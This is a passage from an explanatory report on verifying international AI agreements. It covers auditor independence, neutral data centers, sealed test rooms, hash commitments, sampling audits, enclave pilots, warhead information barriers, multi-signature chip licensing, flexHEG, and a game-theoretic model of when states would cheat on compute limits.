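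| Licensed verifiers | Government sets outcomes, verifiers design tests | The developer, from a licensed list | The verifier, and a court if the developer relies on the result | Government, by revoking the verifier's license |
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | FINRA and the SEC | FINRA and the SEC |

A company that chooses its own auditors could get a clean report for a flawed model even if every auditor is competent and honest. Suppose that a model has a serious flaw and that each of five auditors has a 70 percent chance of finding it. If the company could hire all five in confidence and publish only the best report, the chance of at least one clean report would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent, assuming the auditors' chances of missing the flaw are independent. The Standards Authority could prevent this by making auditors register every engagement before it begins, so that others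 would notice a missing report. It could also assign the auditors itself, which is closer to what FINRA does.

The accord's safeguard is the committee of independent directors. They can hear bad news that managers would rather suppress, but they owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, who may gain from an early release. Certification and licensing put some outside pressure on the auditor, since a firm with many clients would not want to risk its license to please one of them. That pressure is weaker if one client supplies most of the firm's income, which is likely in an industry with a handful of leading developers.

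Someone must also be able to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to have a duty to fix what the testers find, and a channel for telling affected outsiders about failed checks. Amodei's agency would have the most direct tool, the power to block a release. Industry bodies could gain some of this power if Congress made membership compulsory and had an agency oversee them, as it did for the brokers.

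For a treaty, the rival government would need more than a public supervisor in the company's own country. Under the accord, the rival would receive no report. Even a published report would come from an auditor hired by the company under suspicion and licensed by that company's government. The rival would have more reason to believe an auditor it had helped choose, if both governments approved the scope of the audit and received the same report.

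## Equipment that all sides have inspected

Two rival governments might find it easier to agree on a machine than on an auditor. A computer could hold both the company's records and the rival's tests, run a program that both sides had read in advance, and answer yes or no. Neither side would see the other's material.

The best argument for this approach is that people can't unlearn a secret. Harack and colleagues consider ways to stop an inspector from passing one on. The mildest is a ban on working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. The most extreme is for the inspector to live and work for years in a place cut off from outside networks, which they think is unworkable in most situations. Both sides can erase a computer's memory and watch each other do it. They can also take apart a spare copy of the machine, but nobody can examine a person's loyalties in this way.

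People would still have to agree on the program, guard the building and decide what to do if the result is "no". These jobs don't require access to secrets, so a government that would never show its model weights to an international body might still let that body guard the building.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues propose to check a data center's work afterwards and in a different building. For the site with 10,000 H100s, it would go roughly like this:

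1. Experts from both governments inspect the company's data center and a smaller one under neutral control. They compare the chips and cables with the declared design, and install cameras, seals and other sensors that would reveal later tampering.
2. While the company's chips work, inspected hardware calculates cryptographic commitments to the data, the code and the results. The rival government receives these short codes, and the company keeps the records themselves.
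3. The company later sends the records, encrypted, to the neutral data center.
4. The computers there recalculate the commitments and compare them with the ones the rival already holds. An altered record won't match.
5. The rival's tests enter the same computers, also encrypted, and agreed software runs them on the records. For a training limit, they might add up the computation and look for training runs disguised as customer service.
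6. Both governments receive the result, and the computers delete the rest.

In this scheme, the company chooses when to reveal its records, so an agreement would have to set deadlines. If the parties check only a sample, the rival should pick it after the commitments have arrived, because a company that picked its own sample would choose records that show no violations.

A commitment is usually a hash, a number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method it is 256 bits long, whether the file is a sentence or a month of training data. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one, so the company can't substitute a different record later. The rival can't work backwards from the hash to the file, but it could guess what the file contains. If a record could contain only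 "training" or "customer service", the rival could hash both phrases and see which one matched. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

A record could still have been false from the start, so inspected hardware has to make the commitments. Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is confidential computing, which the H100 and newer chips already offer and which can show what code ran on what data. The other is to put devices on the network cables, which could commit to all the data passing between groups of chips. A flaw in the chips would probably not affect the cable devices, so the parties could use both and compare the results.

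The two governments could also lock each new model until it passed the tests, with each side holding one of the two keys needed to unlock it. A company that had spent heavily on training would then have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, though the rival government could withhold its key just to cause delays.

The scheme works only for rules that software can test. It is also harder to apply to AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because they can send data out of the building and bring data in. Harack and colleagues think this problem may have no solution. AI agents now use the internet routinely, so the gap is serious for rules about how AI may be used, though smaller for limits on training.

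When software can't settle a case, the proposal would let a human assessor examine selected data inside the neutral building, if the company's side agreed. The assessor would send out a single bit, compliant or not. Both sides have to be sure that no other information gets out with it, and one suggestion is to signal the result with a flag that observers can see from far outside the site. The assessor would be subject to the restrictions on people who have seen secrets, so governments would want to use human assessors rarely.

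### Who guards the neutral data center

A third country or an international institution would control the building, and the home government and the rival would add their own security checks. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both.

The choice of host country matters even if the host can't read the data, because the host could seize the building by force, controls which equipment and technicians reach it, and can listen for signals coming out. The rival would fear for its secret tests if the building were in the company's home country, and the company would fear for its model if the building were in the rival's. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer a host that isn't closely aligned with either. They expect the host to gain little power from this role, and even less if several countries host such sites, because no host could then win concessions by threatening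 to close its own.

Someone might still storm the building while secrets were inside, so each side might keep the right to erase or destroy every memory device there without asking the other. A guilty company that used this right to destroy evidence would have to submit the same records again, because the originals would still be at its own data center and the rival would still hold the commitments. An agreement could require the company to keep the originals for a fixed period, and could treat repeated erasures as a refusal to cooperate.

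Governments could also run some of their ordinary AI work on chips at neutral sites. A government would then risk losing those chips if it left the agreement, which would make its promise to stay easier to believe.

Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some of the security problems. They call the neutral data center a major crux for AI verification because several of their proposals depend on it. Baker and colleagues also note that engineers have yet to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

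### Three computers in a sealed room

A company may refuse to let its records leave the building, even in encrypted form. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, builds on his fiber-optic checkpoint, which has a sealed test room inside the company's own data center. In this version, simple devices called network taps make the hashes. Cankaya calls the design "low-trust" because it contains no chip that both governments have to trust.

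The room holds at least three small groups of computers from separate suppliers. The home government trusts one group, the rival trusts another, and the remaining one belongs to a third party. All three recheck every record that the rival challenges, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree.

The rival's computer holds the company's secrets during this process, so the company has to make sure that the computer can't leak them. The computer's messages pass through a relay that the company controls, which converts the light signal into an electrical one and back, and can also change the timing. This removes any information hidden in the light or in the pauses between signals. A splitter then returns a copy of the message to the rival's computer, which checks that the relay has not altered it. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way links.

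Repeating an AI calculation takes powerful chips, which are also the hardest to trust. Cankaya's design lets untrusted chips repeat the calculation, while a much simpler device holds the company's claimed answer and compares it with their result. Because the chips never receive the claimed answer, a rigged chip can't fake a match.

The repeated calculation also has to match the original to the last digit. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To solve this, Cankaya would have the company record the chip type, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated exact repetition on a small model, using software he hasn't yet made efficient.

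A challenge can fail in several ways. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the company fails outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the company may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room, but the rival still learns something from the lack of one. A compromised computer could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate faults, so the parties have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. How they investigate also matters, because a company that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught.

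### How many records to recheck

Suppose the company secretly carries out a training run of 10^24 FLOP at the example site and records it as customer service. The run takes about 700,000 of the 21.6 million chip-hours in a quarter, or 3.2 percent. If the chips work in groups of 100, the rival can choose from 216,000 group-hours, of which about 6,900 have false records.

With 3.2 percent of the records false, the formula for random audits, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives these chances:

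| Group-hours checked | Chance of picking a false record | Share of the site's work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 80% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.09% |

100 similar chips could repeat the work for 100 checks in about four days. Spreading the run over a year would not help the company. Only 0.8 percent of each quarter's records would be false, but 100 checks per quarter would again give the rival a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record over the year.

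A secret run of a fixed size is easier to hide at a larger site. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 0.32 percent of the site's computing time, and the rival would need about 1,000 checks to have a 96 percent chance of catching it. The rival would still have to repeat only 0.05 percent of the site's work. The size of the site makes no difference when a rule is about a percentage, such as the share of requests that break the rules.

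If a recheck exposed a false record only half the time, 100 checks would have an 80 percent chance of catching the company, and the rival would need 200 to get back to 96 percent. The company might also leave the record blank for the hours of the secret run and say the chips were idle. Cankaya suggests filling the memory of supposedly idle machines with random data and asking for random pieces of it back, which would show that they had no room for other work. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it included their disks.

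Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the sealed room. The company could prove mathematically that a declared model produced an answer, without revealing the model even to the rival's computer. The proofs are very slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that needs about 13 minutes on one AI chip to prove a single request to a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving only a random sample of requests makes this more practical. He calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips producing proofs all day could show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.03 percent of requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips. Harack and colleagues considered such proofs impractical at scale. Cankaya keeps them as his second choice, partly because nobody has worked out how to reproduce a chip's exact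 rounding inside a proof.

### What the pilots protected

Parts of these designs have already been tested in practice, including in a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the demonstration used an enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from whoever operates the machine.

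Both organizations used public material in place of secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology problems instead of a confidential test. Each organization also provided a fake version of its file so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the original. Both organizations then read and approved the program. The encrypted files were sent to an enclave on a Microsoft server with an H100, where the program ran the model on the biology problems. The researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and deleted the remaining data.

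The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organizations could use this technology together, but not that either would trust it with a real secret. It measured convenience and paperwork and did not test resistance to attack. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would normally want to hide. A larger test would need many chips, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal information about the model.

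In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a commercial Gemini model with confidential prompts. The prompts came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

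The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side can check the enclave before sending anything. The chip signs a list of hashes of the software it has loaded. The signature also covers a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one. The user compares the hashes with those of the published source code, which anyone can recalculate. To avoid exposing the architecture, each side can black out parts of its own program, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

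The protection can fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, so the testers depended on the chip makers to protect their prompts from Google. That may be acceptable for commercial safety tests, but a government testing a rival's military model for knowledge of secret weapons would want more protection.

Both pilots covered the fifth step of the Oxford scheme, which is running secret tests on secret files. Neither connected the tested files to what a company's chips had been doing for the previous three months. An enclave can prove which model it tested, but a company could submit a harmless model and use another one elsewhere. The commitments made at the company's own data center are supposed to prevent this, but they have not yet had a comparable trial.

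### Thirty years of warhead electronics

Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. Before a country dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that the container holds one. They could measure its radiation, but a detailed reading would reveal the warhead's design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a detector connected to a sealed computer that shows only a green or a red light.

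The country that owns the warhead worries that the measuring device secretly stores the reading, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures. Both sides want to be the last to examine the device alone before it is used, but only one can be.

American laboratories built several such devices. One, CIVET, ran jointly developed software on simple hardware and showed inspectors only whether an item had passed. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers for material from surplus weapons, but inspectors never used them under an agreement.

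Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country dismantling one, and Britain played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the material in the warhead. Scientists from the two countries designed a simple information barrier together, so that neither country had to accept a device the other had designed alone. They could build one that worked, but it was much harder to give inspectors confidence that nobody had altered the particular unit in front of them, even though the two countries were allies and no real secret was at stake.

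Researchers at Princeton later built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975, reasoning that nobody at the time would have thought to give it a back door for warhead inspections. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a figure of 80 billion for an H100. According to Cankaya, both sides only ever trusted extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

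Governments never urgently needed to finish this work, because their treaties limited missiles and deployed warheads, which inspectors could count. They might try harder if an AI agreement depended on it. Even so, this history is strong evidence that the United States and China would not trust the same advanced chip. Harack and colleagues accept that nobody can fully examine a finished chip of this kind without destroying it. They propose putting the verification functions into much simpler devices, which the two sides could manufacture together in older factories.

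Cankaya avoids the shared chip, which is a better answer to the warhead problem. But his design depends much more on the sealed room, where the rival's computer handles model weights. He acknowledges that a leak of only a few bits could matter. He still has to work out how to supply the room with power securely and how to install each party's computers without giving anyone a chance to tamper with them. These are difficult questions, but engineers have more experience isolating a room than proving that a chip has no back door.

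### Confidential computing against a capable state

Commercial enclaves mainly protect customers from a dishonest or careless cloud company. A government that owns the building and can spend years on an attack is a much stronger opponent. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the H100's enclave to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They also know of no civilian AI data center that experts believe could resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

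The software around the chips can fail too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that Meta built on AMD and Nvidia hardware to process private messages. The security firm found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. The audit led to fixes, which supports letting outsiders inspect such systems. But it also shows that attested software can have serious flaws, which a hostile government might find first and keep secret.

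Users can rebuild most of an enclave's software from public code, but they have to trust AMD or Intel for the lowest layers. These companies and Nvidia are American, so China would have to believe that they could resist pressure from the US government. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

Supporters of these systems reply that cheating works only if it goes undetected. Cameras and guards can watch the machines for physical tampering, while separate devices produce their own commitments. An attacker would have to defeat all of them at once and make every record look normal. Ansari argues that governments should ask for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

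Hardware that only reveals tampering protects the verifier from cheating better than it protects the prover from theft. A rival that finds a broken seal learns that the company may have hidden a training run, and can then investigate or leave the agreement. But if the seal shows that someone has copied the company's model, the secret has already been lost. Keeping secrets in the company's own building, as Cankaya proposes, reduces the risk of theft, but the rival's equipment must then operate in a place the company controls.

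### Time and cost

The time estimates depend on how much new hardware a design needs. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months of focused work. They expect a complete system for data centers to take a few years of serious effort, though confidential computing on existing chips might provide a head start. Building new functions into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the functions. By then chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to ensure that all new chips included them.

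Cankaya wants a system that companies can add to existing data centers in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. He caps its cost at 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware and would prefer 1 percent. If the example site's H100s cost about $30,000 each when new, they cost $300 million in total, so the system could cost $30 million at most and ideally $3 million. These are design goals rather than estimates, and at least one part, a fixed-circuit filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic, does not exist yet.

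The running costs are also uncertain. Enclaves slow an H100's calculations by less than 5 percent, according to both OpenMined pilot reports, and in the sampling example the rival repeats only a tiny share of the work. But somebody has to guard the test rooms around the clock, store the company's records and investigate every unexplained fault. A neutral data center would also require a new building, with every component inspected by both governments. Two governments that wanted to enforce a training limit in 2027 would have to begin with human inspectors and chip counts, and add the machines as they became ready.

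## Licenses and rule changes that need several signatures

Checks in a sealed room or a neutral data center happen after the chips have run. If a check finds a forbidden training run, the model already exists, and other governments have to decide how to respond. AI chips could instead run large jobs only with a digital license signed by several governments. No government could then start a forbidden run, loosen the rules, or switch off a rival's chips on its own.

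Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that chips that run only under agreed rules would work where threats fail, against terrorists who don't fear punishment or powerful states that can withstand it. The chips would also make an agreement harder to leave. Russia could suspend New START by announcing it, but a government that renounced an AI agreement would have to manufacture new chips to escape the rules, which would give the others time to react. This may be the main attraction for a country that is falling behind in AI, because a promise from today's leader may mean little in ten years, but the country could still use its own key to block a change to the rules.

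Chips that enforce rules themselves would also need less monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that governments might not need to track or inspect most AI chips once such a system is mature.

### How a chip would check a license

A license is a short digital file that permits a particular chip to do a certain amount of work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it could work:

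1. The issuer signs the license with a private key, a number that nobody else knows. The chip stores a matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and uses it to confirm the signature.
2. The chip compares the device number in the license with its own, so one license can't unlock many chips. It also rejects any license whose serial number is no higher than the last one it accepted, so nobody can use a license twice.
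3. A meter counts the chip's work, for example in clock cycles, the ticks that pace its calculations.
4. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until it receives a new license.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. Ansari describes a version for AI chips in which an unlicensed chip's performance would fall to 1 percent of normal. The license can reach the chip by any route, including by hand, so the method would also work at military sites with no internet connection.

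Expiry matters because a company that owns chips controls which messages reach them, and could block a signal telling them to stop. The license would still run out, so Petrie and colleagues consider withholding the next one the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

The allowance has to be small. At the example data center, a license that let all 10,000 H100s work for a week would permit about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the stricter training limit of 10^24. The governments would have to renew the licenses every two or three days, or the chips would have to distinguish training from other work. Frequent renewals would also leave less time for tampering, and Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request could trigger an inspection. But AI chips often break down, so a missed renewal would be weak evidence of cheating.

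A single issuer would have enormous power over everyone who uses the chips. A 2024 proposal therefore divided the "start switch" for very large training runs among several parties, who would all have to sign before the chips could start. Its precedent was the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person. The proposal said such a drastic measure might be justified only in extreme circumstances, because it would also give great power to everyone with a veto. It added that the signers would need to know enough about a run to judge it, which again raises the problem of protecting the company's secrets.

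### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three people receive the values of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3:

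- 7 + 3 = 10
- 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

Two points determine a line, so any two of the three people can recover the secret. The first two see that the value changes from 10 to 2 in one step, a difference of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 is 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Someone who knows only that the first share is 10 has learned nothing about the secret, because every value from 0 to 10 is still possible. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope (a secret of 6, for example, would need a slope of 4), and all the slopes were equally likely. To require three people instead of two, the person dividing the secret would use a curve with an *x*² term.

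A real key is far too long to guess, but to use a key split this way, the holders have to bring their shares together on one machine. Whoever controls that machine could copy the complete key and sign alone from then on. The person who split the key also knew it. Systems that need many signatures therefore avoid putting the key together. In threshold signing, the holders create their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists anywhere. Each holder uses a share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into a signature that is valid for one document only.

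In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) choose an even simpler method. Each party has its own ordinary key, and the chip counts valid signatures from different parties until it has enough. This also shows who signed, so a government that licensed a forbidden run could not deny it later. Proving that a government did not sign something is harder, because the proof would have to cover every device that contains its key.

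### The internet's root key

People have shared control of an important key in this way since 2010. DNSSEC is a system of digital signatures that lets computers confirm that the address they receive for a website is genuine. All its signatures depend on one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of that key in sealed devices at two guarded sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites for a ceremony:

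1. Seven volunteers from outside ICANN are assigned to each site. Each has the key to a deposit box there, which contains a credential for the device.
2. At least three of the seven open their boxes and use their credentials to activate the device.
3. The device signs the working keys for a coming three-month period. The root key itself stays inside.
4. ICANN broadcasts the ceremony and publishes the script and the records.

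Harack and colleagues mention this ceremony as a way to manage keys at a jointly controlled site. It shows that a small group can keep a worldwide system running with signatures that expire every few months. The ceremony also went ahead in April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, after some volunteers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough working keys for nine months.

Rival governments could hardly rely on that solution, because neither would mail its key to the other's staff. ICANN owns the buildings and could drill open the boxes, so the volunteers protect the key mainly by making misuse hard to hide. A treaty would need guards from both sides.

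### How many signatures to require

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its election because a trustee had lost his part of the decryption key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Three trustees each held one part, and decrypting the result required all three. The association decided to vote again with a 2-of-3 rule, which requires only two parts. This allows for one lost part, but it also allows two dishonest trustees to decrypt votes together, which the original rule prevented.

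The same tradeoff applies to every k-of-n rule. With *k* signatures required out of *n*, an action can survive *n* − *k* refusals or lost keys, and blocking it takes one more, *n* − *k* + 1. For five keyholders, the choices are:

| Rule | Holders who can act without the rest | Refusals needed to block | Lost keys it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
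| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

When *k* of *n* holders must sign a new rule, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it, one more than Aarne and Petrie write. Under a 4-of-5 rule, their formula gives one vote, but if one holder refuses, the other four can still sign. A negotiator who relied on their formula would wrongly think she had secured a veto.

The number of signatures to require depends on what happens without them. If chips need a license for ordinary work, requiring few signatures protects their owners. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so that all of them would have to agree to withhold it before anyone's chips stopped. Requiring many signatures is safer for approving a very large training run or loosening a rule, because the danger there comes from going ahead.

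Keyholders don't need equal votes. Suppose the United States and China have two votes each, three other members have one each, and a new rule needs six of the seven votes. Either great power could then block the rule alone, while a smaller member would need a partner. If one small member lost its key, the remaining members could still pass a rule if they all agreed. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in some form, as they have in existing treaties. Smaller states could share a single key as a bloc.

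Large multinational companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote, according to Aarne and Petrie. Chip makers are already in a stronger position, since many chips accept new firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) only if the manufacturer has signed it. Their expertise would be useful in votes on security fixes. Aarne and Petrie would require a supermajority of signatures for a new version of the whole system and fewer for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Companies could help decide technical changes but not vote on limits or individual training runs, where an AI developer could use its vote to delay a competitor. Company votes would also be a problem in a treaty if the US government could tell Nvidia how to vote, because Nvidia's vote would in effect be a second American one.

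### The flexible hardware proposal

The most detailed plan for shared control of chips is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three linked reports on it, published in April 2025 by overlapping groups of authors. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All of the AI chip's data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could either report what the AI chip did or block work that broke a rule. If anyone broke the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

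To enforce a training limit, chips would record how many operations had contributed to each piece of data and pass that record along with the data. The record would have to list each chip's operations separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

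A company might try to get around the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the half-trained model, and feeding it into a new run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor confirm where such data came from, or that the chips accept it only after a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in ten stages would take more than two years.

The guarantee processor's rules would need regular updates as AI changes. Aarne and Petrie suggest the following procedure:

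1. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. The manufacturer puts their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly.
2. Each update expires, for example after three months. If the owner has not installed a new one by then, the chip locks. Early versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a majority of them can extend the current one.

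Since every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate more risk than the others.

Without the third step, any approver could coerce the others by threatening to withhold its signature until every chip locked. This would be especially dangerous if the approver were a government that had secretly found a way to free its own chips. Extension by majority prevents a single approver from doing this, but not a small group. If the United States, China and the European Union were the three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

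Letting one approver extend the rules alone would end the hostage problem but make double signing possible. Suppose all three sign a stricter update after learning of a new danger, but one also secretly signs an extension of the old rules for its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed. The other approvers could ask for digital proof of which version each chip was running, but the cheating government could say that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest keeping each signing key inside another guarantee processor, which would number every document and would not sign two that conflict. They leave the details to future research.

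Expiry would be less threatening if a chip returned to fallback rules instead of locking. These rules might permanently allow any work on small clusters and the use of models already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare such a guarantee to a bill of rights. States might then accept a 4-of-5 rule without a veto, because losing a vote would not shut down their hospitals' or banks' AI services. But leading AI countries would still object to an indefinite loss of their ability to do advanced research. A permanent fallback could also contain a security flaw that nobody could fix without the owners' cooperation.

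Another safeguard is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would stop anyone from imposing abusive rules on existing chips, but also from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. A ratchet would make most sense if governments agreed on very strict rules after a serious accident and added exceptions as they learned what was safe.

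Some people might welcome a system in which disagreement stops everything, because AI development would then continue only with the consent of all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if it applied only to research chips, while chips that serve customers kept running under fallback rules.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask whether such an agreement would last. If one side breaks it, the other finds out and also leaves, and an unrestricted AI race begins. They give the lasting agreement a value of 1 and define three other quantities:

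- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with the value of the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of human control over AI.
- *P(W | D)* is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. A state that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat if

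*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning. Since 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, both states must believe that the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race is less than 1/1.125, or about 89 percent, which means a risk of catastrophe of more than about 11 percent. If winning is worth 2, the risk must be more than about 33 percent.

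The paper also states that cheating is never worthwhile when *P(doom)* is greater than 1/*U(W)*, but its own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U(W)*. With a prize of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent, not 67 percent, so the mistake makes agreements look less stable than they are in the model.

The model leads Aarne and Petrie to think that an agreement that only lets states check each other may be more stable than binding rules, even though binding rules sound safer. If verification exposes a violation, the victim can abandon the limits immediately, so the cheater gains only a small lead. With binding rules, a state that had secretly learned to free its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked, and it could veto any update that would release them. If verification keeps the cheater's chance of winning at 50 percent, a prize of 1.5 is not worth cheating for,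 even with no risk of catastrophe. If locked chips raise that chance to 90 percent, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 26 percent to deter the cheater.

There are two arguments for binding rules over verification. When an agreement based on verification collapses, both states have many unrestricted chips that they can immediately use for forbidden work, so the race could be faster and more dangerous. Binding rules would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because the cheating would be detected too late. Aarne and Petrie considered such a quick advantage implausible in 2025.

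The numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. A government would probably rather lose a race than suffer a nuclear war, and if losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the risk needed to deter cheating in the first example rises from 11 to 17 percent. The model also assumes that the agreement removes all danger. If it leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk from a race has to be about 16 percent. Aarne and Petrie consider 10 percent a reasonable minimum for the risk from a race, partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. But the decision would depend on what political leaders believe, and a leader who thought the risk was 5 percent would cheat in this example.

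Fear that a rival will cheat makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose the prize is still 1.5, the first mover's chance is still 75 percent, the risk is 20 percent, and two states that cheat at the same time have equal chances. Cheating is then worth 0.9 if the rival complies and 0.6 if the rival also cheats. Complying is worth 1 if the rival complies but only 0.3 if the rival cheats. A state that sees more than a 25 percent chance of its rival cheating therefore does better by cheating too, even though the inequality holds. Evidence that reassures a rival is thus valuable even if neither side wants to break the rules.

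The two sides may also start from unequal positions. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will stay in the agreement only if it thinks the risk is above 17 percent. The weaker side could offer concessions, and if these raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2, the leader would gain nothing by leaving even if it saw no danger. But the model has only two players, so it leaves out companies and third countries, which could pull ahead while the two rivals kept their promises.

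### Who should issue the licenses

Harack and colleagues compare three places to put a licensing system. One is with the prover, which would issue its own licenses while the verifier watched each one. At the example site, the home government would sign the licenses, and the rival would check that none covered a forbidden run. This would protect the home government from having its chips switched off for unrelated reasons. But the home government could also leave the agreement and keep using the chips, so the licenses would provide additional evidence but wouldn't constrain it.

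If the rival issued the licenses instead, a government would be more reluctant to leave the agreement because its data center would stop. But the rival could also stop the data center during a trade dispute. Two governments might accept this risk if each licensed the other's chips, since nuclear deterrence also depends on mutual vulnerability. Harack and colleagues imagine each side setting the maximum speed of the other's chips, so that it could respond to a small violation by slowing them slightly, though they call this very hypothetical.

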